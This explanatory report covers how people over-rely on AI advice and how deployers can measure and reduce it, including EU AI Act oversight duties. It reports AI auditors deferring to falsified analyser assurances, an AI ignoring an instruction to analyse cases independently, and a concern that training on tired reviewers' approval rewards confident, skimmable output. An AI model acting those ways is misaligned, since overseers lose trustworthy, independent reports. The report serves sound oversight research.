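Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that AI explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the advice is easier than doing the task alone. *Trusting the Tool* cites both results, which are compatible if some explanations mainly persuade people while others help them check the advice.

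A persuasive explanation can still improve overall accuracy if the tool is right often enough. Suppose the explanation raises people's accuracy from 90% to 96% when the advice is right but lowers it from 40% to 25% when the advice is wrong. Their overall accuracy rises from 82.5% to about 85% with a tool that is right 85% of the time, but falls from 70% to about 68% with a tool that is right 60% of the time. In this example, the explanation helps only if the tool is right more than about 71% of the time. An explanation that improved people's accuracy when the advice was wrong, without reducing it when the advice was right, would help with any tool that made mistakes.

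A citation with a link lets readers quickly confirm that a page contains a particular number, but it does not speed up checking whether a summary has left out something important. Citations should therefore protect people better against false statements than against omissions.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants in total. It concluded that explanations may make AI systems more acceptable to users but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI.

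The review also offers some evidence that the effort of checking matters. It cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people were more likely to trust automation too much when it was harder to verify that it was working correctly. Romeo and Conti therefore recommend explanations that encourage people to verify advice independently.

The reviewers' selection of studies may make explanations look worse than they are. They searched for studies of automation bias or over-reliance and left out work that dealt only with trust. They also excluded conference papers, although much of the research on explanations appears at conferences. The review is therefore stronger evidence that explanations can fail than of how often they fail.

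### Telling people that advice came from an AI

The simplest form of provenance for advice is a notice that an AI produced it. Labels on public media often make people more doubtful, so such a notice might make professionals check the advice more carefully.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. In one version, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. In the other, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the suggestion came from a colleague or from an AI grading system.

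The suggested mark was always three points from the fair mark. The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' own marks were from the fair mark.

| | Suggestion from a colleague | Suggestion from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought an AI had suggested it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between teachers, the gap between the AI and the colleague was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The paper's headline figure of a 22% increase comes from this adjusted gap. The unadjusted averages in the table differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient marks, the difference could easily be due to chance.

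This kind of comparison is needed to answer Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection that wrong advice misleads people whoever gives it. They were partly right, since teachers who thought the mark came from a colleague still ended up 1.4 to 1.9 points away from the fair mark, which they could have worked out by counting the correct answers. But attributing the harsh mark to an AI made the error somewhat larger, so the source can matter too.

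It isn't clear why only harsh marks had this effect. Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness made the AI seem more competent, and in their statistical analysis, perceived ability accounts for much of the effect. However, teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's for both harsh and lenient marks. They gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

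The experiment also had no group that saw the suggested mark without a source, so it can't show whether teachers would have corrected more errors if nobody had told them that an AI was involved. It does suggest that a deployer can't rely on the notice alone to make experts more careful, even when the right answer is easy to find.

### When the checker is another AI

If people don't check an AI adviser enough, a deployer could have a second AI system check it, but an AI checker can also accept another tool's output too readily. *Trusting the Tool* tested this in 16,572 security audits using 11 AI model configurations. The models examined C and C++ functions from before and after programmers fixed a vulnerability. Some audits included notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it.

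The researchers falsified some of the notes, either by claiming that the code contained a safety check it lacked (a false assurance) or by claiming that an existing check was missing (a false alarm). The models also had the code, so they could have tested either claim.

False assurances, which give an auditor little reason to look further, reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and often improved it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

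In a preliminary test, one model did worse with a checklist. It correctly judged both versions of a function in 10 of 30 pairs without notes and in 11 with them. When the researchers presented the notes as a checklist, it got five or six pairs right, because it labeled more functions safe after working through the list.

Telling the models to be more sceptical did not reliably solve the problem either. The most successful instruction was to treat assurances as claims to verify, but its benefit disappeared when the researchers tested it on new code. Checking each note in a separate step and then showing the auditor which notes were false worked better. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points, but the gain for a second model was half as large and could have been due to chance.

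These results matter to anyone who treats agreement between two tools as confirmation. Suppose an analyser gives false assurances about 100 vulnerable functions, and an AI auditor would catch 60 of them if the analyser's notes were accurate. If the false assurances lower its detection rate by 19 points, the auditor catches only 41. A reviewer might think two independent checks had found the other 59 safe, but the auditor passed 19 of them because of the analyser's mistake. The line-up in Robert Williams's case gave a similar impression of independent confirmation.

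One way to avoid this problem is to withhold the analyser's notes from the auditor. In these tests, that would have lost little accuracy, because true notes improved it by only about two percentage points, a difference that could have been chance.

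## Which changes to the tool or the workflow reduce over-reliance?

A deployer can change what a tool displays, when it displays it, or how people practise using it. A change that makes people reject more wrong advice may also make them reject more right advice. Suppose a measure raises people's accuracy by g when the advice is wrong and lowers it by h when the advice is right. With a tool that is right in a share p of cases, the measure reduces mistakes if:

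(1 − p) × g > p × h

This is the same as p < g / (g + h). A measure that gains 20 points when the advice is wrong and loses 2 when it is right therefore helps only if the tool is right less than about 91% of the time.

### A quality rating for each piece of advice

A tool's overall accuracy doesn't show which of its outputs to doubt, so some designs rate each output separately. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each one. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six.

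One group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw its accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light showed the average confidence rating from three AI models. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was to be red when the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only when it reached 100%, and orange in between.

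In an earlier trial by the same group, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14 points. The ratings may recover about half of that loss, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The 7.6-point gain is an average over cases with right and wrong advice. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, physicians scored about 15 points higher on those. But green lights may also have led them to accept good recommendations. The trial also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the lights and how much from the general accuracy figure.

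A rating is also automated advice, so people can over-rely on it too. In an invented example, a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. Without ratings, people catch 40% of the errors. With ratings, they catch 90% of the errors marked red but only 10% of the others. The ratings also wrongly mark 90 correct recommendations red.

| | No rating | Good rating | Poor rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors marked red | – | 80 | 30 |
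| Errors that people catch | 40 | 74 | 34 |
| Mistakes after wrong advice | 60 | 26 | 66 |
| Mistakes despite right advice | 18 | 35 | 35 |
| Total mistakes | 78 | 61 | 101 |

The poor rating is worse than no rating, because people stop checking whatever isn't red. In this example, a rating reduces mistakes overall only if it marks at least 59 of the 100 errors red.

Ratings may also work less well in a hospital than they did in the trial. The researchers created the errors by altering ChatGPT's recommendations, so the three models rated mistakes that no model had made. In ordinary use, the mistakes would be ChatGPT's own. One of the three raters was the same model that wrote the recommendations, so it might miss its own errors, and the other two might be prone to some of the same ones. A trial with naturally occurring errors would be a better test.

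### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is meant to make people work on the problem themselves, rather than tell them how far to trust the answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

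Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some of these also saw a note when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove. The last row is approximate because it is calculated from the published averages.

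| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing more than tripled the recovery rate, but people still did much worse with wrong advice than they would have alone. It also seems to have lowered accuracy by about five points when the advice was right, which would explain why overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the gain was 19 points when the advice was wrong, forcing reduces mistakes only if the tool is right less than about 79% of the time. That threshold is very rough because the five-point loss could be due to chance.

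People found the forcing designs more complex. When the advice was wrong, they also tended to do worst with the designs they liked and trusted most, so a deployer who chooses a design by user satisfaction may choose the one that protects people least. This fits a wider preference for avoiding mental effort. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University found this preference across many kinds of task in an analysis of more than 100 studies.

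The benefit may also depend on the person. Buçinca and colleagues measured participants' "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people who scored high. Among those who scored low, the rise from 3% to 6% could have been due to chance. But on the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove, both groups gained about equally.

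Forcing designs do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

A gentler approach is to give people only part of an explanation and let them work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this on finding the shortest route through a network (264 people) and on correcting spelling and grammar (210 people). Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but *AI Watchdog* notes that showing the complete solution worked even better. A full solution is easy to check on tasks like these, so hiding part of it may remove useful evidence.

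### Do clinicians defer less when they judge first?

The evidence that clinicians defer less to AI when they make their own diagnosis first is weaker than some accounts suggest. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from 12 photographs each. Some gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion. Others answered after seeing the suggestion, then reconsidered their answer with the suggestion hidden. The two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly.

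The order did seem to affect deference. Xu and colleagues called physicians deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. Showing the AI first raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points when a language model explained the suggestions. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first.

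But a physician could count as deferential without relying on the AI. The physicians' unaided first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and each saw only two or three wrong suggestions, so someone who ignored the AI completely would still get all of those cases wrong about three-quarters of the time. The 153 physicians were also divided among eight versions of the experiment, about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference amounts to three or four people.

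Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found some advantage in showing physicians the AI's analysis first. Seventy American physicians worked on difficult written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%, and those who judged first averaged 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, those who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, which was statistically significant.

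The AI in that trial scored at least 87% on its own, compared with 75% for physicians using ordinary references. Sticking with a first answer is usually a mistake when the adviser is that accurate. The trial also included no planted errors, so it mainly tested how well physicians accept correct advice.

The clearest evidence for making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice comes from teaching. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave trainee teachers in China 12 classroom scenarios and asked them to choose a teaching plan and the reason for it. A panel of experts had decided the best answers. Half of the AI's recommendations were right and half were misleading. The analysis comparing people who judged first with people who saw the AI's recommendation first covered 148 participants.

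| | AI first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after misleading advice | 37.3% | 53.5% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 46.8% | 25.8% |
| Correct after right advice | 66.2% | 65.2% |

When the AI's advice was misleading, trainees who made their own judgment before seeing it did about as well as a third group that had no AI, while trainees who saw the advice first did worse than that group. Judging first therefore seems to have prevented most of the harm.

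The loss after right advice is less certain. The measured loss of one point was not significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a larger one. If the true loss were five points, judging first would reduce mistakes only if the advice were right less than about 76% of the time. The advice in Yan's experiment was right half the time, which favours any measure that makes people more resistant to advice.

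Differences in advice quality therefore explain much of the conflict between these experiments. For judging first to help, people's first answers also need to be accurate. Those of Yan's trainees often were, but the physicians in the dermatology experiment had low initial accuracy. Judging first did not help in the heart-sound experiment, where people's first answers were good but they lost confidence in them.

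People who make their own judgment first can still reject correct advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that doctors examining the food pipe for disease disregarded the AI's correct indications in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust the AI.

#### Keeping the AI's answer independent

When physicians judge a case first, their answers can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues asked physicians who judged first to paste their answers into the system along with the case. They instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) also reports that clinicians' views can make an AI's advice better or worse. A physician who has made a mistake may then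 receive what looks like independent agreement. Software can prevent this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

In Everett and colleagues' study, physicians who judged a case before seeing the AI's advice took about a minute longer per case, roughly 9%, though this difference could be due to chance. Judging first may also reassure patients. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found, in an experiment with invented consultations, that people's dislike of diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician made an independent assessment first.

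### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

Another way to protect a good first answer is to withhold advice that might make it worse. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, examined data from an earlier experiment in which people estimated the risk that a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, both before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate. In 36% of cases, the person's first estimate was closer to the truth than the algorithm's, and seeing the algorithm's estimate made the person's answer worse in about a third of those cases.

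Noti and Chen therefore built a system that decides when to give advice:

1. The person reads about a defendant and estimates the risk.
2. A second model compares that estimate with the algorithm's and predicts which is closer to the truth, using the details of the case.
3. If the algorithm's estimate is likely to be better, the person sees it and can revise their own. Otherwise, the person's first estimate stands.

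The second model was trained on 6,250 estimates that 250 people made about defendants whose outcomes were known. The system was then tested on 1,096 people recruited online, each of whom assessed 50 defendants.

The main score was 1 minus the squared error. If someone estimates a 30% risk for a defendant who then breaks the terms, the error is 0.7 and the score is 0.51.

| | Average score | Share of differing advice that people adopted exactly |
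|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.719 | – |
| Advice on randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 68% |
| Advice on every case | 0.770 | 31% |
| Advice chosen by the trained model | 0.781 | 74% |
| Advice only when the algorithm really was closer | 0.825 | 72% |

The trained model gave advice in 37% of cases and chose correctly whether to advise 74% of the time. People did significantly better with it than with constant advice, but the gain was small compared with the benefit of having any advice at all. The last row shows how much choosing cases perfectly could add, which isn't practical because it requires knowing the outcome in advance.

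People also responded more strongly to advice when they saw it less often, even when the cases with advice were chosen at random. Noti and Chen call this the scarcity effect. It helps people follow correct advice, but it could also make them more likely to follow any wrong advice they are shown.

Selective advice also changed which mistakes people made. Counting an estimate above 30% as high risk, and using the share of defendants in the data who broke their terms (32.6%), the published error rates imply these results for 1,000 defendants:

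| | Advice on every case | Advice chosen by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rated high risk | 256 | 154 |
| Wrongly rated low risk | 136 | 168 |
| Total | 392 | 322 |

Selective advice led to 102 fewer false alarms than constant advice, but about 31 more missed risks. It would do more harm overall if a missed risk were more than about three times as harmful as a false alarm. A deployer could train the second model to account for the harm from each type of error.

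Working alone on most cases may also help people keep their own judgement. Without advice, participants gave 10.5% of defendants a risk of zero, and they were unusually accurate when they did. The algorithm never gave a zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost never did either. Those who saw its estimates only selectively still gave zeros 11.0% of the time.

One weakness is that people may read the absence of a flag as approval, much as they do with a missing AI label. This could not change an answer in the experiment, because a person's first estimate became final if the software did not flag it. But in a workplace, someone who knows that the software flags answers that differ from its own might put less effort into the first answer.

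#### Abstaining and offering several answers

A tool can also abstain, giving no advice when its confidence is low. This is simpler than Noti and Chen's system because it doesn't require the person's answer, but it also can't detect whether the person needs help. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, abstaining on low-confidence cases would have been sensible, because unaided raters were more accurate on them than the AI. If the raters had been much less accurate than the AI on those cases, abstaining could have withheld useful advice.

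Abstaining also does not prevent mistakes the tool makes with high confidence. Like Microsoft's proposal to show the public only high-confidence provenance results, it withholds weak but useful evidence.

A tool with low confidence in its answer can instead return a set of possible answers. The person then makes the final choice, but the set may omit the right answer or draw attention to bad ones. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested a related form of advice, in which an AI listed treatment plans to consider or avoid.

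| Share of clinicians choosing a listed plan | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Good list of options to consider | 29.7% | 57.2% |
| Poor list of options to consider | 1.8% | 17.8% |
| Good list of options to avoid | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Poor list of options to avoid | 15.5% | 4.1% |

Presenting the plans only as options did not stop clinicians from following poor advice. Almost none would have chosen the poor suggestions on their own, but more than one in six did after seeing them listed. The lists of plans to avoid had little benefit because clinicians already avoided the risky ones. When a list wrongly included a good plan, fewer clinicians chose that plan.

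These lists differed from a set of answers that a tool widens when its confidence is low. A fair comparison would measure how people do on the same cases when the same AI's output is shown as a single answer, shown as a set, or withheld when its confidence is low.

### Warnings, training and experience of errors

Warnings are the easiest measure to add, and their wording seems to matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people classify images of invented tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic errors. Telling them that the AI was wrong 20% of the time reduced their tendency to follow its errors more than the equivalent statement that it was right 80% of the time did.

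A general warning about errors and bias also reduced mistakes in later experiments. But people who had both the AI and the warning still made more mistakes than people who worked alone.

A warning can also lead people to reject good advice. Vicente and Matute cite experiments by Kim and Song in which people accepted fewer recommendations after learning how accurate an AI was, whether the figure described its successes or its errors. This helps only if most of the recommendations they reject are wrong.

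Longer training does not reliably prevent over-reliance either, since planted errors misled physicians who had been trained in AI in the earlier trial in Pakistan. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those who did, their scores fell by about 20 points on average, rather than the 14-point average for the whole group. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped somewhat.

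Medical schools are trying more practical exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then worked with a chatbot. The paper also notes that there has been little evaluation of such training.

Seeing a tool make mistakes may teach people more than hearing about them. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people followed an AI less after seeing it fail early on. Other work suggests that this can make people too reluctant to use it. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, three early errors made no clear difference, but participants did not learn which values were wrong, so some may not have noticed the errors.

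Feedback may be essential to reducing over-reliance. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes research led by Steven Shaw of the Wharton School on people letting AI do their reasoning for them. Shimabukuro (2026), a commentary written with AI assistance, reports that paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback raised the share of faulty AI answers they overrode from 20.0% to 42.3%. Even then, people were 44 percentage points less accurate when the AI was wrong than when it was right. Beck and colleagues' bonus had no meaningful effect, perhaps because it went only to the top 10% and came without feedback.

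### Regular work without the tool

Bainbridge's argument that unused skill fades suggests that people should regularly work without the tool. There is little direct evidence that this preserves skill. Doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study did almost half of their later examinations without AI, and their detection rate in those examinations still fell. The rate did not fall at the Japanese centre, where half of the rooms had no AI. Neither study compared different amounts of unaided work.

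Unaided work may not be useful practice if people have already picked up the tool's mistakes. In an earlier experiment, Vicente and Matute found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same kind of error when they worked without it. Practice with feedback on the correct answer would probably be more useful than switching the tool off.

If a tool raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, switching it off for one case in ten adds about ten mistakes per 1,000 cases. A deployer can avoid most of these mistakes by asking people to record an unaided answer in those cases, then showing them the advice before anyone acts on the decision. This gives people practice and measures how accurate they are without the tool, although they may try less hard if they know that advice is coming.

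### Planted test cases

Airport security has another way to keep people practised at finding rare problems. Software inserts images of weapons or explosives into X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener that the threat was artificial. Screeners therefore see more threats than they would in ordinary luggage and get immediate feedback on any they miss.

A deployer could plant wrong advice in the same way. If a tool is wrong once in 200 cases, someone who reviews 1,000 cases will see about five real errors, and may never learn about the ones they miss. Planting 20 errors gives them 20 more chances to learn. The software must reveal each planted error before the decision takes effect, because otherwise it could harm a patient.

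The 1993 flight-simulator experiment indirectly supports planting errors, since people noticed far more failures when the automation's reliability varied. But that automation failed much more often than most deployed tools do. None of the trials of AI advice described above tested whether planting errors during normal work helps people catch more of the tool's real ones.

Planting errors could also make reviewers trust correct advice less. In this example, 20 planted errors raise the share of wrong advice that reviewers see from 0.5% to about 2.5%. If this makes them reject another 2% of the tool's correct advice, they will make about 20 extra mistakes per 1,000 cases, compared with at most five prevented by catching every real error. Planting errors is therefore easier to justify when missing an error is much more harmful than rejecting correct advice, as when a baggage screener misses a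 bomb.

The planted errors also need to resemble the real ones. In the emissions experiment, people caught most misprinted numbers but missed most errors that required applying the accounting rules to spot. If a deployer planted only misprints, reviewers would get very little practice at finding the errors they usually miss.

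## What must deployers monitor, and what should they do when output quality is doubtful?

The law currently requires less monitoring of automated advisers than many deployers may expect. In the European Union, rules on labelling AI content now apply, but those on supervising high-risk AI systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, deployers must largely decide for themselves how to check whether their reviewers still catch errors.

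### EU duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, who use them in their work. Its most detailed rules cover "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its purpose, such as identifying people remotely by their faces, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

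The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article mentions automation bias, but requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. That is a modest aim, since planted errors misled physicians in Pakistan even though they had trained in evaluating AI output.

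Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a remote biometric match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate. Two people who compare the same two photographs can still make the same mistake.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

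In July 2026, the EU postponed both articles. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reasons as late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. This is the position on 5 December 2026:

| Duty | Status |
|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI (Article 4) | Applies |
| Label deepfakes and some AI-written text (Article 50) | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
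| Add machine-readable marks to AI output (Article 50) | Applies since 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Oversight and deployers' duties for listed high-risk uses (Articles 14 and 26) | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

Even after those dates, the high-risk rules will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private clinic could therefore use an older diagnostic tool for years without having to meet the duties in Article 26.

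The standards for high-risk systems are still mostly missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one, on quality management, had appeared by then. Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, and in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* calls the July changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only buy time.

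#### Labels under Article 50

Providers of generative AI must mark its output so that software can detect it. Deployers must separately label deepfakes in a way that people can see or hear without special tools, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Deployers must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless someone holds editorial responsibility for the text and it has undergone human review or editorial control. The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge. A spelling check does not count. This standard is useful for any reviewer, although under this rule it only determines whether text needs a label.

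These rules leave a lot of AI content unlabelled. They do not cover people who post deepfakes for private, non-professional reasons, and they do not require labels on content from before 2 August 2026 or on properly reviewed AI text. Europeans therefore can't take a missing label as evidence that no AI was involved, even if every company obeys the law.

### What counts as meaningful review?

Outside the EU, a 2020 Washington State law lets state and local agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if those decisions are "subject to meaningful human review". *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) covers this law and 40 other policies from around the world. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven, including Washington's, ask for meaningful human input.

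The third group generally calls for reviewers who have the competence and authority to overrule the tool, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information. Guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, adds that a decision still counts as solely automated if a person has merely "rubber-stamped" it. But Green found no definition in any of these policies precise enough to determine whether a particular review was meaningful.

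Green mainly objects that people can't do what the policies ask of them. In one study Green cites, London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule risk scores, frequently to detain people whose scores favored release. They also treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Green then argues that these policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed tools, because an agency can answer criticism of a tool's errors by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that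 a score has no purpose if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

#### When a reviewer improves on the tool

The earlier break-even condition compares people using a tool with the same people working alone. Green's objection calls for a comparison with the tool alone. Using the same symbols, a reviewer corrects (1 − p)·r of the cases and spoils p·(1 − a), so review reduces mistakes if:

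(1 − p) × r > p × (1 − a)

If a tool is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who makes the wrong decision in 2% of the cases where the tool is right must correct more than 18% of its errors to do better than the tool alone. If the reviewer makes the wrong decision in 10% of those cases, the threshold rises to 90%. Green's evidence suggests that many people would not correct enough errors to improve on the tool.

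Green acknowledges that child welfare workers in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's errors, and that better design could help others do the same. People also want a human to decide for reasons other than accuracy, such as having someone consider circumstances the tool leaves out. Green's argument is strongest against rules that treat the presence of a reviewer as proof of safety.

Green proposes that agencies justify a tool in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and that the public then review and approve the plan. This would catch tools that were unsuitable from the start. But an approved tool can deteriorate, and the people overseeing it can become complacent, so agencies also have to keep collecting evidence after approval.

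### The burden on users

AI agents make review harder because they take many steps and ask people to approve some of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that companies have left most oversight to users without giving them the means to do it. A user has to pursue their own goal, judge the agent's plan, grant permissions, check the results and foresee side effects, often faster than they can read. After many approval requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

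The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer's job harder. Mitchell and colleagues infer this risk from how developers train models and do not measure it.

A defender of human review could reply that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents change. They accept that better logs and explanations are part of the answer, but no display can make up for long shifts or for reviewers who don't know the subject.

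The defender has a better reply to the paper's claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Some of the evidence for that claim comes from developers' accounts of their own work and from a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, which is a different task from supervising an agent. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no large, lasting loss of ability after doctors stopped using AI. There is stronger evidence for the claim that one person has too much to check, which does not depend on lost skill. In the Magentic-UI study, people supervising several tasks at once accepted answers that the agent had partly guessed.

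Mitchell and colleagues disagree with some people's view that better-aligned AI will make human review unnecessary. They argue that current safety rules rely on human oversight, and that training on people's preferences can't replace that oversight if those people have stopped looking closely.

### What to measure

A deployer can find out whether review works in its own setting by having experts audit a random sample of finished cases. The sample has to include cases in which the reviewer accepted the tool's advice, because that is where errors from over-reliance occur. The experts should reach their own answers before they see what the tool or the reviewer decided.

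| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Tool accuracy | Compare the tool's advice with the auditors' answers |
| Acceptance of right and of wrong advice | Count how often reviewers followed each kind |
| Recovery rate | Count how often reviewers reached the right answer after wrong advice |
| Time per decision | Use software logs, and compare cases of similar difficulty |
| Unaided performance | Have reviewers record an answer before they see the advice, in a random sample of cases |
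| Results by subgroup | Split every measure by site, equipment, type of case and group of people affected |

Rejecting wrong advice does not guarantee a correct decision, because a doctor may rightly reject the tool's diagnosis and then choose another wrong one.

#### Why the override rate misleads

Many deployers will find it easiest to count how often reviewers overrule the tool, but that count doesn't show whether they overrule it in the right cases. Suppose two departments each handle 1,000 cases with a tool that is right in 900 of them, and that reviewers always find the right answer when they override wrong advice.

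| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of wrong advice | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Overrides of right advice | 20 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Total mistakes | 40 | 180 |

The override rates are identical, but Department B makes more than four times as many mistakes. It would make only 100 if it accepted everything.

According to Green, the British regulator's guidance warned that if people agree with a tool too often, their decisions may count as solely automated. Setting a target for overrides in response would be a mistake with a good tool. If a tool is right in 990 of 1,000 cases, reviewers who override it 100 times must reject correct advice at least 90 times.

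A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for a decline, which could mean that reviewers are deferring to the tool or that the tool has improved. An audit of the tool's accuracy over the same period would help show which.

#### How many cases to audit

Estimating the recovery rate takes a larger audit than estimating the tool's accuracy, because only cases with wrong advice count. Suppose auditors check 200 cases, the tool is wrong in 20, and reviewers recover in eight of those. The deployer then knows the tool's accuracy to within about four percentage points, but its estimate of a 40% recovery rate could be off by more than 20 points.

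A deployer would need about 92 cases with wrong advice to estimate the recovery rate to within ten percentage points. That means auditing roughly 920 cases if the tool is wrong 10% of the time, and 4,600 if it is wrong 2% of the time. Planted errors can supply some of these cases without such a large audit, if they resemble the tool's real errors.

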